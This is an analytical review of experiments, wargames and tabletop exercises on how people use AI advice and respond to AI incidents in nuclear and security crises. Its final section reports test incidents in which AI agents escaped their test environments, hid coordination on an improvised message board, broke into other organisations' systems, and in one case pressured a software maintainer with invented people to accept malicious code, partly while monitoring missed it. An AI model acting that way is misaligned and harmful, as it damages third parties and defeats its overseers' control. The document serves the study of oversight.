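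The volunteers were future lieutenants who spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, and their mistakes harmed no one. Identifying an aircraft with the help of a screen is a plausible job for a junior soldier, so the task is closer to the cadets' future work than a presidential decision would be. It still provides little evidence about commanders, who must often decide whether to act on an identification that someone else has made.

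### What each design controls

The two experiments have opposite strengths.

| | Nuclear simulation | Aircraft task |
|---|---|---|
| First answer before the advice? | No | Yes |
| Comparison with a human adviser? | No | Yes |
| What players know about the AI's quality | Its results in four earlier crises | One sentence about its testing |
| When the AI is wrong | Once, in the test crisis, and for one group also in training | About half the time, at random |
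| Evidence the player can check | 25 indicators | A picture and a guide |
| Final decision | Whether to launch | Whether to keep the first answer |

The aircraft task is better for studying what changes a person's mind, since it records an answer before the advice. Because the human and AI advisers use the same words, any difference in their effect must come from the label. But people in the rounds without advice have no chance to revise, so the task can't measure how often they would change an answer just from taking a second look.

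The nuclear simulation is better for studying how trust develops, because players see the AI succeed or fail before they have to rely on it. Players are also asked to take an action with grave consequences in the story, which may stir feelings about war that a picture of a wing doesn't.

A researcher could combine the two by giving some players in the nuclear simulation a human analyst with the same record as the AI, and by asking for a provisional decision before showing the advice. Making a provisional decision might make people more stubborn, so some players should skip it. The study would also have to be much larger. If 31% of people launched on an AI's advice and 20% on a human's, researchers would need about 240 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

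### Professionals in crisis simulations

Some researchers have worked with people closer to real security decisions. Pogrebna and Paul's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making* describes a workshop that included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Participants tried a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis in which information was uncertain and some of it came through an AI. Such a workshop can reveal where experts think an AI would mislead them, but measuring how often an AI actually misleads them would require a comparison like the ones above.

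Professionals' ideas about AI may also affect how they act when an adversary uses it. VCU News describes simulated crises in which the security researcher Christopher Whyte confronted professionals with attacks involving AI. Those who believed AI could completely replace them acted without restraint and against their training. Experience and education moderated the professionals' responses to attacks that AI assisted, but not to the most extreme AI threat. This suggests that expertise may protect people only in familiar kinds of crisis. The results don't show whether the same people would follow an AI's advice, because the AI in these crises was the attacker.

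### Launch decisions in virtual reality

A survey can impose a time limit but can do little to make someone feel responsible for a nuclear war. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt tried to create more of that feeling with The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation. The player is sworn in as US president and learns that missiles appear to be heading for the country. The player has only minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the attack destroys America's land-based missiles. Human aides provide the information and the options, and no AI is involved.

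According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021. They ran one experiment and two controlled observations and concluded that a president under attack may not weigh costs and benefits the way US nuclear policy assumes.

Riles, introducing an interview with Weiner in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, writes that two thirds of players launch, even when they hear that the warning may be a false alarm. ISPR's earlier *'15 minutes to save the world'* quotes Kütt as saying that "only very few decided not to respond". The two descriptions don't quite match, and neither includes a count of players, so two thirds is best taken as a rough figure. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of what players did and of interviews with them afterwards,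 which should help other researchers check the launch rate and the players' reasons.

The two exercises differed in both scenario and choices, so the sevenfold gap between the headset players' launch rate and the 8.8% of players who launched without an AI in Tao's simulation can't be attributed to virtual reality alone. The headset players were responding to a reported attack, whereas Tao's players were looking at fairly calm indicators and considering a first strike. Tao's survey asked for a yes or no, while the headset players, acting as president, received three options for retaliation and had to think of refusing them all.

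Weiner tested the effect of such a menu in a separate survey experiment. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people chose not to launch when the menu explicitly included that option. Most of those who changed would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner infers that they had wanted to refuse but didn't think of that option under pressure.

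Adding options can also make people more likely to choose a strike. In research by Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and others, participants chose between not striking and using a nuclear weapon that would kill 100,000 civilians. When the researchers added a weapon that would kill two million, more participants chose the smaller strike, apparently because it looked moderate by comparison.

In a simulation with an AI adviser, the menu of options can make it hard to tell how much the AI's advice influenced players. If the menu lists three strikes, the AI recommends one, and most players choose a strike, the menu may have influenced them more than the recommendation did. A researcher can check by giving a comparison group the same menu without the AI. It would also be useful to have the AI write the menu, because an AI that never recommends a launch could still make one more likely by leaving out the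 option to wait.

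## Wargames with expert players

A president who received an AI's warning of an attack would have advisers in the room and an opponent who reacted to her decision. Wargames include both, which single-player simulations usually leave out, and let a crisis develop over several moves, often with players who have worked in defence or diplomacy. But so many things vary at once in a traditional wargame that it is hard to tell what caused the result.

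### Turning a wargame into an experiment

If former officials play through a crisis with an AI that recommends military options and end up at war, the cause may be the AI, a hawkish player, the scenario or the referees. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, point out that a game played once has no comparison case, so it shows one possible future but not how likely it is. They also warn that referees can steer a game towards the result its sponsor wants. They consider such games useful for teaching and for exploring a problem, but say they can't show cause and effect.

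Researchers can solve much of this problem by assigning players to groups at random, running the game repeatedly and changing only one thing between groups. They also restrict players to a menu of actions, because it is hard to compare one team's invented blockade with another's invented cyberattack. Letchford and colleagues add that the menu should be neutral, meaning it includes choices that would count against the researchers' hypothesis. If every option were an attack, for example, the game would make any weapon look dangerous.

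The opponent is harder to control. When two teams play against each other, no two groups face the same situation by the third move. Some researchers therefore use a "1.5-sided" design, in which they script the opponent's moves in advance without telling the players, so that every group faces the same third move. The drawback is that players can't influence the opponent, which will carry out a scripted attack even if a team has made a generous peace offer.

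In the 1950s, two divisions of RAND built competing political-military wargames. One hoped to predict international politics with quantitative methods, while the other treated it as an art and used games to study intuition and judgement. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the quantitative approach came to dominate during the Cold War.

### A rival with known or unknown AI

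The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran 1.5-sided games about AI in early 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises with 29 players in total, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players made decisions for the fictional Green State, which had promised to defend the small Orange State. Orange was in a maritime dispute with Purple State, Green's rival. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike.

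CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups, which sat in separate rooms with a facilitator. Their briefing packs were identical except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group learned how Purple's AI capabilities compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it in its decisions.

In the first round, Purple was putting pressure on Orange but had not attacked. Each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, with six options in each of four categories (diplomatic, informational, military and economic), graded from mild (1) to forceful (6). In the second round, Purple's missiles hit an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing up to 20 Orange personnel and four Green military advisers. Players chose a military response and the part of Purple's military network to target: its sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making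 or weapons. In the third round, Purple attacked Green's satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Players chose another military response and rated the risk that their responses would lead to nuclear escalation.

CSIS reports the following comparisons between the two groups.

| What CSIS compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Mix of diplomatic, informational, military and economic responses, round 1 | No significant difference |
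| Average forcefulness, round 1 | No significant difference |
| Part of Purple's network to target | No significant difference |
| Perceived nuclear risk, round 2 | No significant difference |
| Perceived nuclear risk, round 3 | No significant difference |
| Military response, round 3 | Significantly stronger when Purple's AI was unknown |

CSIS concludes that AI capabilities had no observable effect on strategy. With so few players, however, the games could only have detected enormous effects. A standard way to calculate this converts each proportion p into an angle, φ = 2 arcsin(√p), because the random error in the angle is about the same size whatever the proportion. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level with n players in each group, the two angles must differ by about:

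2.8 × √(2/n)

With 15 players in each group, the groups' angles would have to differ by 1.02 for the games to reliably detect a difference. If 20% of one group chose a particular option, its angle would be 0.93, so the other group's would have to be 1.95, which corresponds to 69% choosing that option. A rise from 20% to 40% would matter a great deal in a nuclear crisis, but the games would have failed to detect it about three times in four.

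Even this is too optimistic, because it treats the players as independent, when players in the same room heard the same arguments. If the choices of any two players in a room had a correlation of just 0.2, 15 players in one room would provide only as much information as about four independent players (15/(1 + 14 × 0.2) ≈ 3.9). The lack of significant differences therefore provides very little evidence about whether the intelligence estimate mattered.

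The one significant difference is also weak evidence. In the third round, players who knew about Purple's AI mostly favoured limited strikes and talked about leaving Purple a way out. The other group argued for "escalating to de-escalate", a strong conventional attack meant to end the fighting, but one persuasive person could have won the rest of that group over. Six independent comparisons also have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant difference where none exists.

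CSIS also noticed that mid-range (level 3) responses made up 36% of first-round choices when Purple's AI was known and 60% when it was unknown. It interprets these responses as probing to find out what Purple could do. The counts behind the percentages, 14 and 23, imply about 39 choices in each group, or 13 players with three choices each, so the analysis may have left out some of the 29 players. The pattern fits the stronger strikes in the third round and would be worth testing with many more rooms.

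A larger version of the same game couldn't show whether AI makes crises more dangerous, because both groups faced a rival that had AI. CSIS's statement that AI "does not pose risks on its own" therefore goes beyond the evidence. CSIS recommends adding groups with other levels of AI, including none.

The games are only indirectly relevant to oversight because CSIS varied what players knew about a rival's AI and gave them no AI advice to check or reject. The games suggest what officials might worry about when an opponent uses AI. For example, players wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region but feared that Purple's automated warning systems would mistake them for preparations to attack. They decided the information was worth the risk.

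### Choosing how much autonomy to allow

In the wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND gave players control over their own AI systems. The game was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. Every side had autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the lead researcher, Yuna Wong, says that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

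RAND's analysis separated who made the decisions from who was in danger. A drone that a person controls puts no crew at risk, while a crewed submarine may follow orders from a computer. According to Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the American and Japanese side relied mainly on human decisions and uncrewed forces, while China relied mainly on machine decisions and crewed forces. RAND considered China's combination the most likely to escalate, because people have less chance to stop a machine's decision and the loss of a crew creates more pressure to retaliate. During the game, players could also change how much autonomy their systems had.

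The game began when China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for decision support, but the carrier was old-fashioned and hardly needed the system. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

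Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare, sinking an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shooting down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. Wong recalls that it was "a different game" after people died.

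RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but the sequence of moves better supports other explanations. Nobody understood the one-ship blockade, and China may have expected attacks on uncrewed targets to provoke little response. Humans also seem to have sunk the submarine deliberately. This was one game with one set of players, and another American team might have ignored the lone destroyer.

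The AI's behaviour in such a game is also partly guesswork. No navy had a system like Laoshi, so its order to blockade one port could only reflect someone's idea of what such a system might do. The Americans' confusion shows how people might react to a baffling order from an opponent's machine, but not that a real system would give one. Tarraf and colleagues avoided this problem in their tactical game by representing AI through changes to the rules and to vehicles' combat statistics. That approach is easier to repeat, but it can't show what happens when people misunderstand a machine's decision.

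RAND's players changed their systems' autonomy to signal resolve, which is the more useful finding for oversight. A commander who sets missile defences to full autonomy for that reason gives up the chance to approve each shot, whether or not the system is reliable enough to fire without approval. Experiments that measure only how well people check an AI's work would miss such decisions. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) later studied a similar choice with 107 national security experts, who decided during a simulated US-China crisis whether an AI weapon could fire automatically.

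### A nuclear crisis played by 115 teams

RAND's game was not repeated. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, repeated a three-hour wargame on an unusual scale, with 580 players in 115 teams at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries. More than half the players had at least 15 years' professional experience, though only 16% claimed expertise in nuclear policy or technology.

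Each team of four to six people acted as a cabinet, with roles such as head of state and defence minister. Their country and its rival had equal military power, including nuclear weapons, and were in conflict over a border region. The researchers randomly varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the rival from launching nuclear missiles, and whether it learned that the rival had such a weapon against it. This made four conditions.

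In the first scenario, the rival stirred up an uprising and took over the region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan and chose actions from a list of 16, then each player filled in a survey. Nobody played the rival, and no referee decided whether a plan worked. The second scenario was the same whatever a team had done in the first, so the researchers could compare a team in Norway directly with one in California.

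No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. The rate was 21% for teams that had the cyber weapon but did not face one, 11% for teams that had it and also faced one, and zero for all other teams. A typical condition had fewer than 30 teams, so 21% and 11% represent only about six and three teams. The difference between teams with and without the weapon is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 21% and 11% could easily be.

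Some teams that faced the cyber threat decided to automate nuclear launches or let lower-ranking commanders order them. One planned to bring its nuclear command "to an autonomous level". These teams apparently gave up some control of their weapons because they were worried about losing it. The teams' written plans show that experienced people consider this option, but give only a rough idea of how often. The researchers made the cyber threat more powerful than a real one would probably be, to study the worst case.

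In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams without the cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway. They had brought their own beliefs about cyberwarfare into the game, which made the conditions less different than the researchers intended. The same could happen in an experiment on AI advice if officials in the group without an AI assumed their intelligence staff were using one, so researchers would have to ask players what they had assumed.

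### Whether games and surveys give the same answer

Schneider and colleagues argue that people behave more realistically in such games than in surveys because they have hours to become absorbed and must persuade their colleagues. Many of their players' plans discussed a port mentioned only in the briefing booklets, which suggests that the players paid attention. Schneider and colleagues also cite Thomas Schelling, a Nobel laureate who ran wargames at RAND, as saying that participants came to see the game as something real or possible. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, adds that players compete and have to live with the consequences of their choices.

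But researchers often remove these features to gain experimental control. The 115 teams had no opponent to respond to and never learned whether their plans worked. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a Hoover Institution explainer, defines wargames partly by the consequences that motivate players. By that standard, the cyber-nuclear game is close to a long group survey, though it keeps the discussion among colleagues, which may be the most important part for a cabinet decision. Goldblum and Reddie acknowledge that experimental rigour may leave players with too little realism and freedom.

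A rich and exciting game can still be unrealistic. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that games give players a strong bias towards action. Someone who has given up a day to play probably wants something to happen, while a real official may be happy to wait. That players are absorbed in a game is therefore weak evidence that they are behaving as they would at work.

SIGNAL, the online wargame designed by Letchford and colleagues, provides a more direct test of whether the choice of instrument matters. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used both SIGNAL and a survey to ask whether countries are more likely to use nuclear weapons when they have smaller ones. Some strategists fear that countries would be more tempted to use a weapon that harms fewer civilians, while others think such a weapon would make threats more credible and so prevent war.

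In the game, three players each ran a fictional country for up to five rounds. They scored points by building towns and bases, collecting resources and holding territory. Two of the three had nuclear weapons. In each round, players placed tokens on the map to signal their intentions and laid action cards face down, then chose which to carry out. Opponents could see that a card was nuclear but not where it would strike. In the control games, the only nuclear weapon was a large one that destroyed six spaces. In the others, players also had a low-yield weapon that destroyed one space, and a weapon whose electromagnetic pulse disabled the infrastructure on one space.

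In the survey, 208 people had to advise a national leader on a rival's new military base, a cyberattack of unknown origin and a nuclear threat. Half had only the large nuclear weapon available, and the other half had all three types. The table gives the regression results as counts.

| | Large weapon only | All three types |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which anyone used a nuclear weapon | 152 of 209 (73%) | 158 of 216 (73%) |
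| Nuclear-armed players who used one first | 152 of 418 (36%) | 158 of 432 (37%) |
| Survey respondents who recommended nuclear use | 34 of 104 (33%) | 67 of 104 (64%) |

*Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, a 2023 presentation by Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, reports 210 control games, but a difference of one game does not affect the result. In the game, the smaller weapons had almost no effect on nuclear use (95% interval for the change: a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of 9). In the survey, they nearly doubled the share of people who recommended nuclear use (interval for the increase: about 19 to 45 points). The two effects differ by far more than chance would explain.

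The survey's counting method probably explains part of the gap. Respondents could recommend as many options as they liked, and those with the smaller weapons had three nuclear options instead of one. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's top recommendation, 9 of the 104 people with only the large weapon chose nuclear use, compared with 16 of the 104 with all three weapons, a difference that could be due to chance. Many respondents seem to have been willing to recommend a small nuclear weapon without preferring it to every other option.

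The game also discouraged nuclear use, because a player had to spend a token to prepare a weapon and an opponent could strike back. The threat of retaliation disappeared in the last round, which players knew was coming. In 41 games, players first used nuclear weapons in that round. Excluding that round, the rate of nuclear use was 61% in the control games and 66% in the others, still not a significant difference.

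Reddie and Goldblum also analysed nuclear use by individual players, but this seems to add no new evidence. The model gives the same estimates as the one for whole games, and its log-likelihood is exactly twice as large, which suggests that it counted each game's outcome once for each of the two nuclear-armed players.

The comparison is good evidence that a game and a survey can produce different answers to what looks like the same question. It can't show which answer is closer to what real leaders would do, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The two exercises also differed in their scenarios, goals and ways of counting nuclear use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format. A cleaner test would randomly assign people from one pool to either format and give them the same options at the same moment in the same crisis.

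The players are another reason for caution. They were chosen for convenience and included volunteers from a Berkeley laboratory and online crowd workers. SIGNAL also has a board version for more knowledgeable players and a discussion version for senior ones, but the 425 games come from the online version. Experience in national security made no significant difference to whether a game turned nuclear, although few players may have had much of it. Goldblum and Reddie later wrote that their work with SIGNAL gave some support to the idea that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely. That support came mainly from the survey.

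### Games with an AI adviser

None of these games compared players who had an AI adviser with players who had none. In August 2025, Rautenbach called for experimental wargames that make this comparison for nuclear decisions. His recent example, from the Institute for Security and Technology, is a tabletop exercise, which he notes wasn't an experimental wargame. There still seems to be no large comparison of expert teams with and without AI advice.

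Other games have given AI different roles. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a council of people and a council run by generative AI each faced a crisis over Taiwan. Staff members played China and responded to the two councils separately, so the crises could develop differently after the first turn. This made it possible to compare the councils' choices, but nobody had to decide whether to trust the AI. In a South China Sea game described by Breaking Defense, the two superpowers deployed large fleets of drones and uncrewed vessels, some under remote control and some run by AI.

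A game with an AI adviser could show whether a group corrects its members' mistakes. In the cyber-nuclear game, one player reported that the team had "overruled and impeached" its head of state for wanting to use nuclear weapons. Colleagues might likewise restrain a leader who follows an AI's bad advice. Or they might find the AI more convincing than the one person who doubts it, especially if they have no time to examine the evidence. Tao's nuclear simulation can't distinguish these possibilities because each player decided alone.

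Researchers could add an adviser to the cyber-nuclear game to test how teams handle wrong advice. Each team would write down its preferred response to the crisis, then receive wrong advice from an AI, the same advice from a human analyst, or no advice, and discuss the crisis again. Recordings of the discussions would show who questioned the advice and whether their teammates listened to them.

The main obstacle is the number of teams needed. If 9% of teams without advice used nuclear weapons, as in the cyber-nuclear game's second scenario, researchers would need about 220 teams in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 18%. With three conditions and five people per team, that is about 3,300 players. Studying a more common outcome could require far fewer teams. If 40% of teams would choose a particular conventional strike without advice and 60% would choose it when the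 AI recommended it, about 100 teams per condition would be enough. That is still far more than the cyber-nuclear game had, and finding enough senior officials to fill them would be difficult.

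## Tabletop exercises about AI incidents

A tabletop exercise is much easier to repeat than a wargame because the players only talk and nobody has to play the opponent. RAND's Day After AGI exercises take two hours, and players need no preparation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but roughly means an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. According to Rich Girven of RAND, his team ran 52 exercises in the year to October 2025, using nine scenarios. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

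### The Robot Insurgency in two turns

This exercise simulates a meeting of the US National Security Council. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months in 2025, with 11 to 14 players each time. The facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a cyberattack that has struck self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, then decide what to recommend.

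All four groups spent time discussing who was responsible, because each suspect called for a different policy towards China. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also discourage China from moving against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped human control, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

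In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their goals are unknown. Every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wished the government had already set up a private channel to China for such an emergency. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communication networks that any response would depend on. In two runs, possibly including that one, players argued about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since they might also destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

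At the end, the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first decisions. Their answers could show how many groups had committed to confronting China before learning that they needed its help, but Smith and colleagues don't report the answers separately.

### How notes become findings

A notetaker listens for the questions on which the players' decisions depend, the capabilities they wish they had, and the plans they think someone should have written. The notes include needs that the discussion only implies. If players keep asking who launched the attack, for example, the notetaker can record a need for faster attribution. RAND analysts who watched the exercise then review the notes and choose the issues that seemed to matter most. From the four runs, they identified seven key issues, seven capabilities and five plans.

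This method will almost always produce a list of things the government lacks, because the notetakers are listening for them. A player who thinks existing arrangements would be enough adds little to the list. The choice of issues also depends on the analysts' judgement, and Smith and colleagues don't report how often two analysts reading the same notes would choose the same ones.

They do usually say how many groups raised a point, which helps readers judge how common it was. But even if the four runs were independent, a point that came up in all of them could have a true rate as low as 40%. The runs weren't fully independent, because the team adjusted the scenario and the options between them to sharpen the discussion.

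Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were the only players in the fourth run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Most of the discussion therefore reflects what analysts think officials should worry about. However, the officials in the fourth run also raised the main issues, so those concerns aren't limited to analysts.

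The choice of players can strongly affect an exercise's results. In another RAND scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have built it already. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow China's. Those who worried more about the safety of humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. A team that invited mostly one kind of player would probably have reported a different consensus. A short questionnaire before the exercise would show whether players arrived with these views or formed them during the discussion.

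### Deciding whether there is a crisis

Three exercises, one each for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, presented a less obvious emergency than the Robot Insurgency did. RAND developed them with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and published the results in July 2026.

In the first turn, criminals use the government-backed model, FlowGPT, for large numbers of cyberattacks. If the government acted against the developer, it would be admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it, with few safeguards. The government can no longer solve the problem through its influence over FlowGPT's developer.

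The officials spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a more routine problem. RAND concludes that governments should agree in advance on what counts as an AI crisis. This is plausible, but some of the debate may have been worthwhile. Criminals misuse ordinary software every day, and a rule with too low a threshold could have led the officials into a harmful overreaction.

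To find out whether an agreed threshold helps, researchers would need to give one to some groups and not to others. They could time how long each group took to start discussing a response, and ask independent experts to rate the response without knowing which groups had the threshold. If the threshold shortened this delay by one standard deviation, a measure of how much groups normally differ, about 34 runs, half with the threshold and half without, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RAND held more runs than that in a single year.

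None of these RAND exercises had such a comparison group. Running the same scenario repeatedly shows which concerns recur, but not what causes them. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs could let players trace the attack quickly. If the researchers assigned this ability at random, as experimental wargames do, they could learn whether tracing the attack faster leads to better decisions or just leads players to argue about something else.

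### A pandemic and a race to build AI

RAND's largest published set of tabletop exercises about AI incidents concerns biological weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts for *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether AI had fundamentally changed the biological threat or only made it worse, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them.

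The participants' highest priority was better disease surveillance and earlier warning of outbreaks. These would also help in a natural pandemic, so the recommendation is fairly safe even if the scenario never happens. But it offers little insight into the oversight of AI, and spending two hours in a simulated pandemic probably made participants more likely to choose it.

Intelligence Rising is a longer game in which teams playing governments and technology companies compete to develop advanced AI. In its first tabletop version, two teams played governments and two played companies. Each turn, a team chose up to two actions of any kind, such as negotiating a treaty or stealing a rival's research, and decided what AI research to pursue. The facilitator then worked out what happened.

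*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The lessons come mainly from the memories of three facilitators, who filled in a record form after only 17 of the games. Each facilitator listed lessons separately, and the three then grouped them in a session led by a colleague who had not run any of the games.

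The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They acknowledge that they pushed its stories in particular directions, both deliberately and unintentionally. For example, a facilitator could decide how safe a team's most advanced AI turned out to be. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that running the games made them much more worried that an AI race could lead to war. Some of that worry must come from watching how players behave, but some may come from outcomes the facilitators decided themselves.

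The players were also unusual. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many members of that movement are concerned about AI risk. The facilitators noticed that at least one team championed AI safety in almost every game, and they acknowledge that this may partly reflect the players' own opinions.

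### Premises and reactions

A report on a tabletop exercise usually presents the scenario and the discussion together, so readers can easily mistake a premise for a result. The designers write the scenario, including how well monitoring works and how much the government knows, so only the players' reactions are data.

| Exercise | What the designers decided | What the players did |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Nobody could identify the attacker at first | Wanted a different policy towards China for each suspect |
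| European exercises | The government had no trustworthy way to assess the model | Debated whether they were facing a crisis |
| Viral Uplift | An AI-designed virus escaped and caused a pandemic | Gave priority to disease surveillance |
| Intelligence Rising | Companies would outpace governments that didn't act early | Mostly acted late when playing governments |

The division isn't always this clear. In the Robot Insurgency, every group wanted to shut down vulnerable machines and infrastructure, but in the first turn's scenario the government was already considering a shutdown of digital systems. The players added the question of which systems they could shut down without stopping everything else.

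Some recommendations repeat a premise of the exercise almost exactly. The European officials had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks, and afterwards they wanted independent technical experts who could assess such models. Governments may well need such experts, but the exercise can't show how badly, because its designers decided that the officials would have none. AISI, which helped develop the exercise, is a government body that assesses models, so it also had an interest in that recommendation.

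Sponsors can influence an exercise through the choice of scenario, even if they don't interfere with its findings. RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency from its own income and from donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both of whom have also funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. According to Smith and colleagues, donors have no influence over RAND's findings. But the scenario limits what players can find. A group that spends two hours on rogue agents will ask for ways to fight them, and would ask for something else if the scenario were mass unemployment. Comparing priorities across scenarios, as RAND intends to do, would help only if the set of scenarios were reasonably balanced.

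### A claim about monitoring

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has drawn a stronger conclusion from its own exercises. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026) stated that exercises in April and June 2025 "showed" monitoring and response lagging well behind the capabilities of current and near-future models.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the April exercise, held alongside a symposium in Washington. After learning about the institute's research on AI risks, participants played organisations such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They received ambiguous intelligence that an AI company might have lost control of a system, and later saw signs of foreign interference and hints that China might have achieved AGI. One participant said there was "no plan, no manual"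 for this. The institute concluded more modestly at the time that current models of crisis response "may not be equipped" for the speed and ambiguity of such threats.

The exercise better supports the modest version. Players who don't know what to do in an invented crisis provide some evidence that officials lack a plan, but none about how quickly a real company would notice a misbehaving agent, because the designers decided what the players would learn and when. The account of the April exercise also doesn't give the number of players or the method used to record and analyse what they said. The institute planned to use the results in foundation-funded research on loss of control and human oversight, so it had a reason to find the subject important.

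The incidents that companies and AISI disclosed in July and August 2026 are much better evidence about monitoring. In each case, AI agents in cybersecurity tests took unauthorised actions against real systems or people.

In the first case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There had been earlier warning signs. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* says that OpenAI teams saw misaligned activity by agents in late May but didn't raise the alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents that had improvised a message board to help them move through the network, and decided that the test didn't need to stop.

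Anthropic didn't discover its own cases until it searched the records of 141,006 test runs after Hugging Face's disclosure. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic found three incidents in which agents had gained access to other organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how staff reacted much faster once they had an alert. On 28 July, AISI's general security system flagged unusual data transfers. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The activity had started three days earlier, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. AISI later found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious one, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people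 to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

Monitoring was therefore inadequate in at least some of these tests, as the institute claimed, but often because nobody had set up suitable monitoring, not because good monitoring couldn't keep up. The institute notes that none of the tests had real-time monitoring and that some safety filters were off. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

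OpenAI's failure in June was different because people investigated the tool's alert and then let the test continue. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes this as part of a pattern of OpenAI missing warning signs despite having evidence. The European officials' debate about what counts as a crisis seems to resemble this decision more than anything in the institute's exercise does. A rule that staff must stop any test in which agents build their own communication channel would have required them to stop this one.

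A rule that staff should stop a test after a strange alert is easy to write once an incident has happened. The staff on duty may have seen many strange but harmless alerts, and stopping a test for each one would have been disruptive. Outsiders can't calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate without knowing how many alerts the staff received and how many they handled correctly. Incidents become known only if somebody eventually notices them, so the public record leaves out the worst monitoring failures and probably most of the successes.

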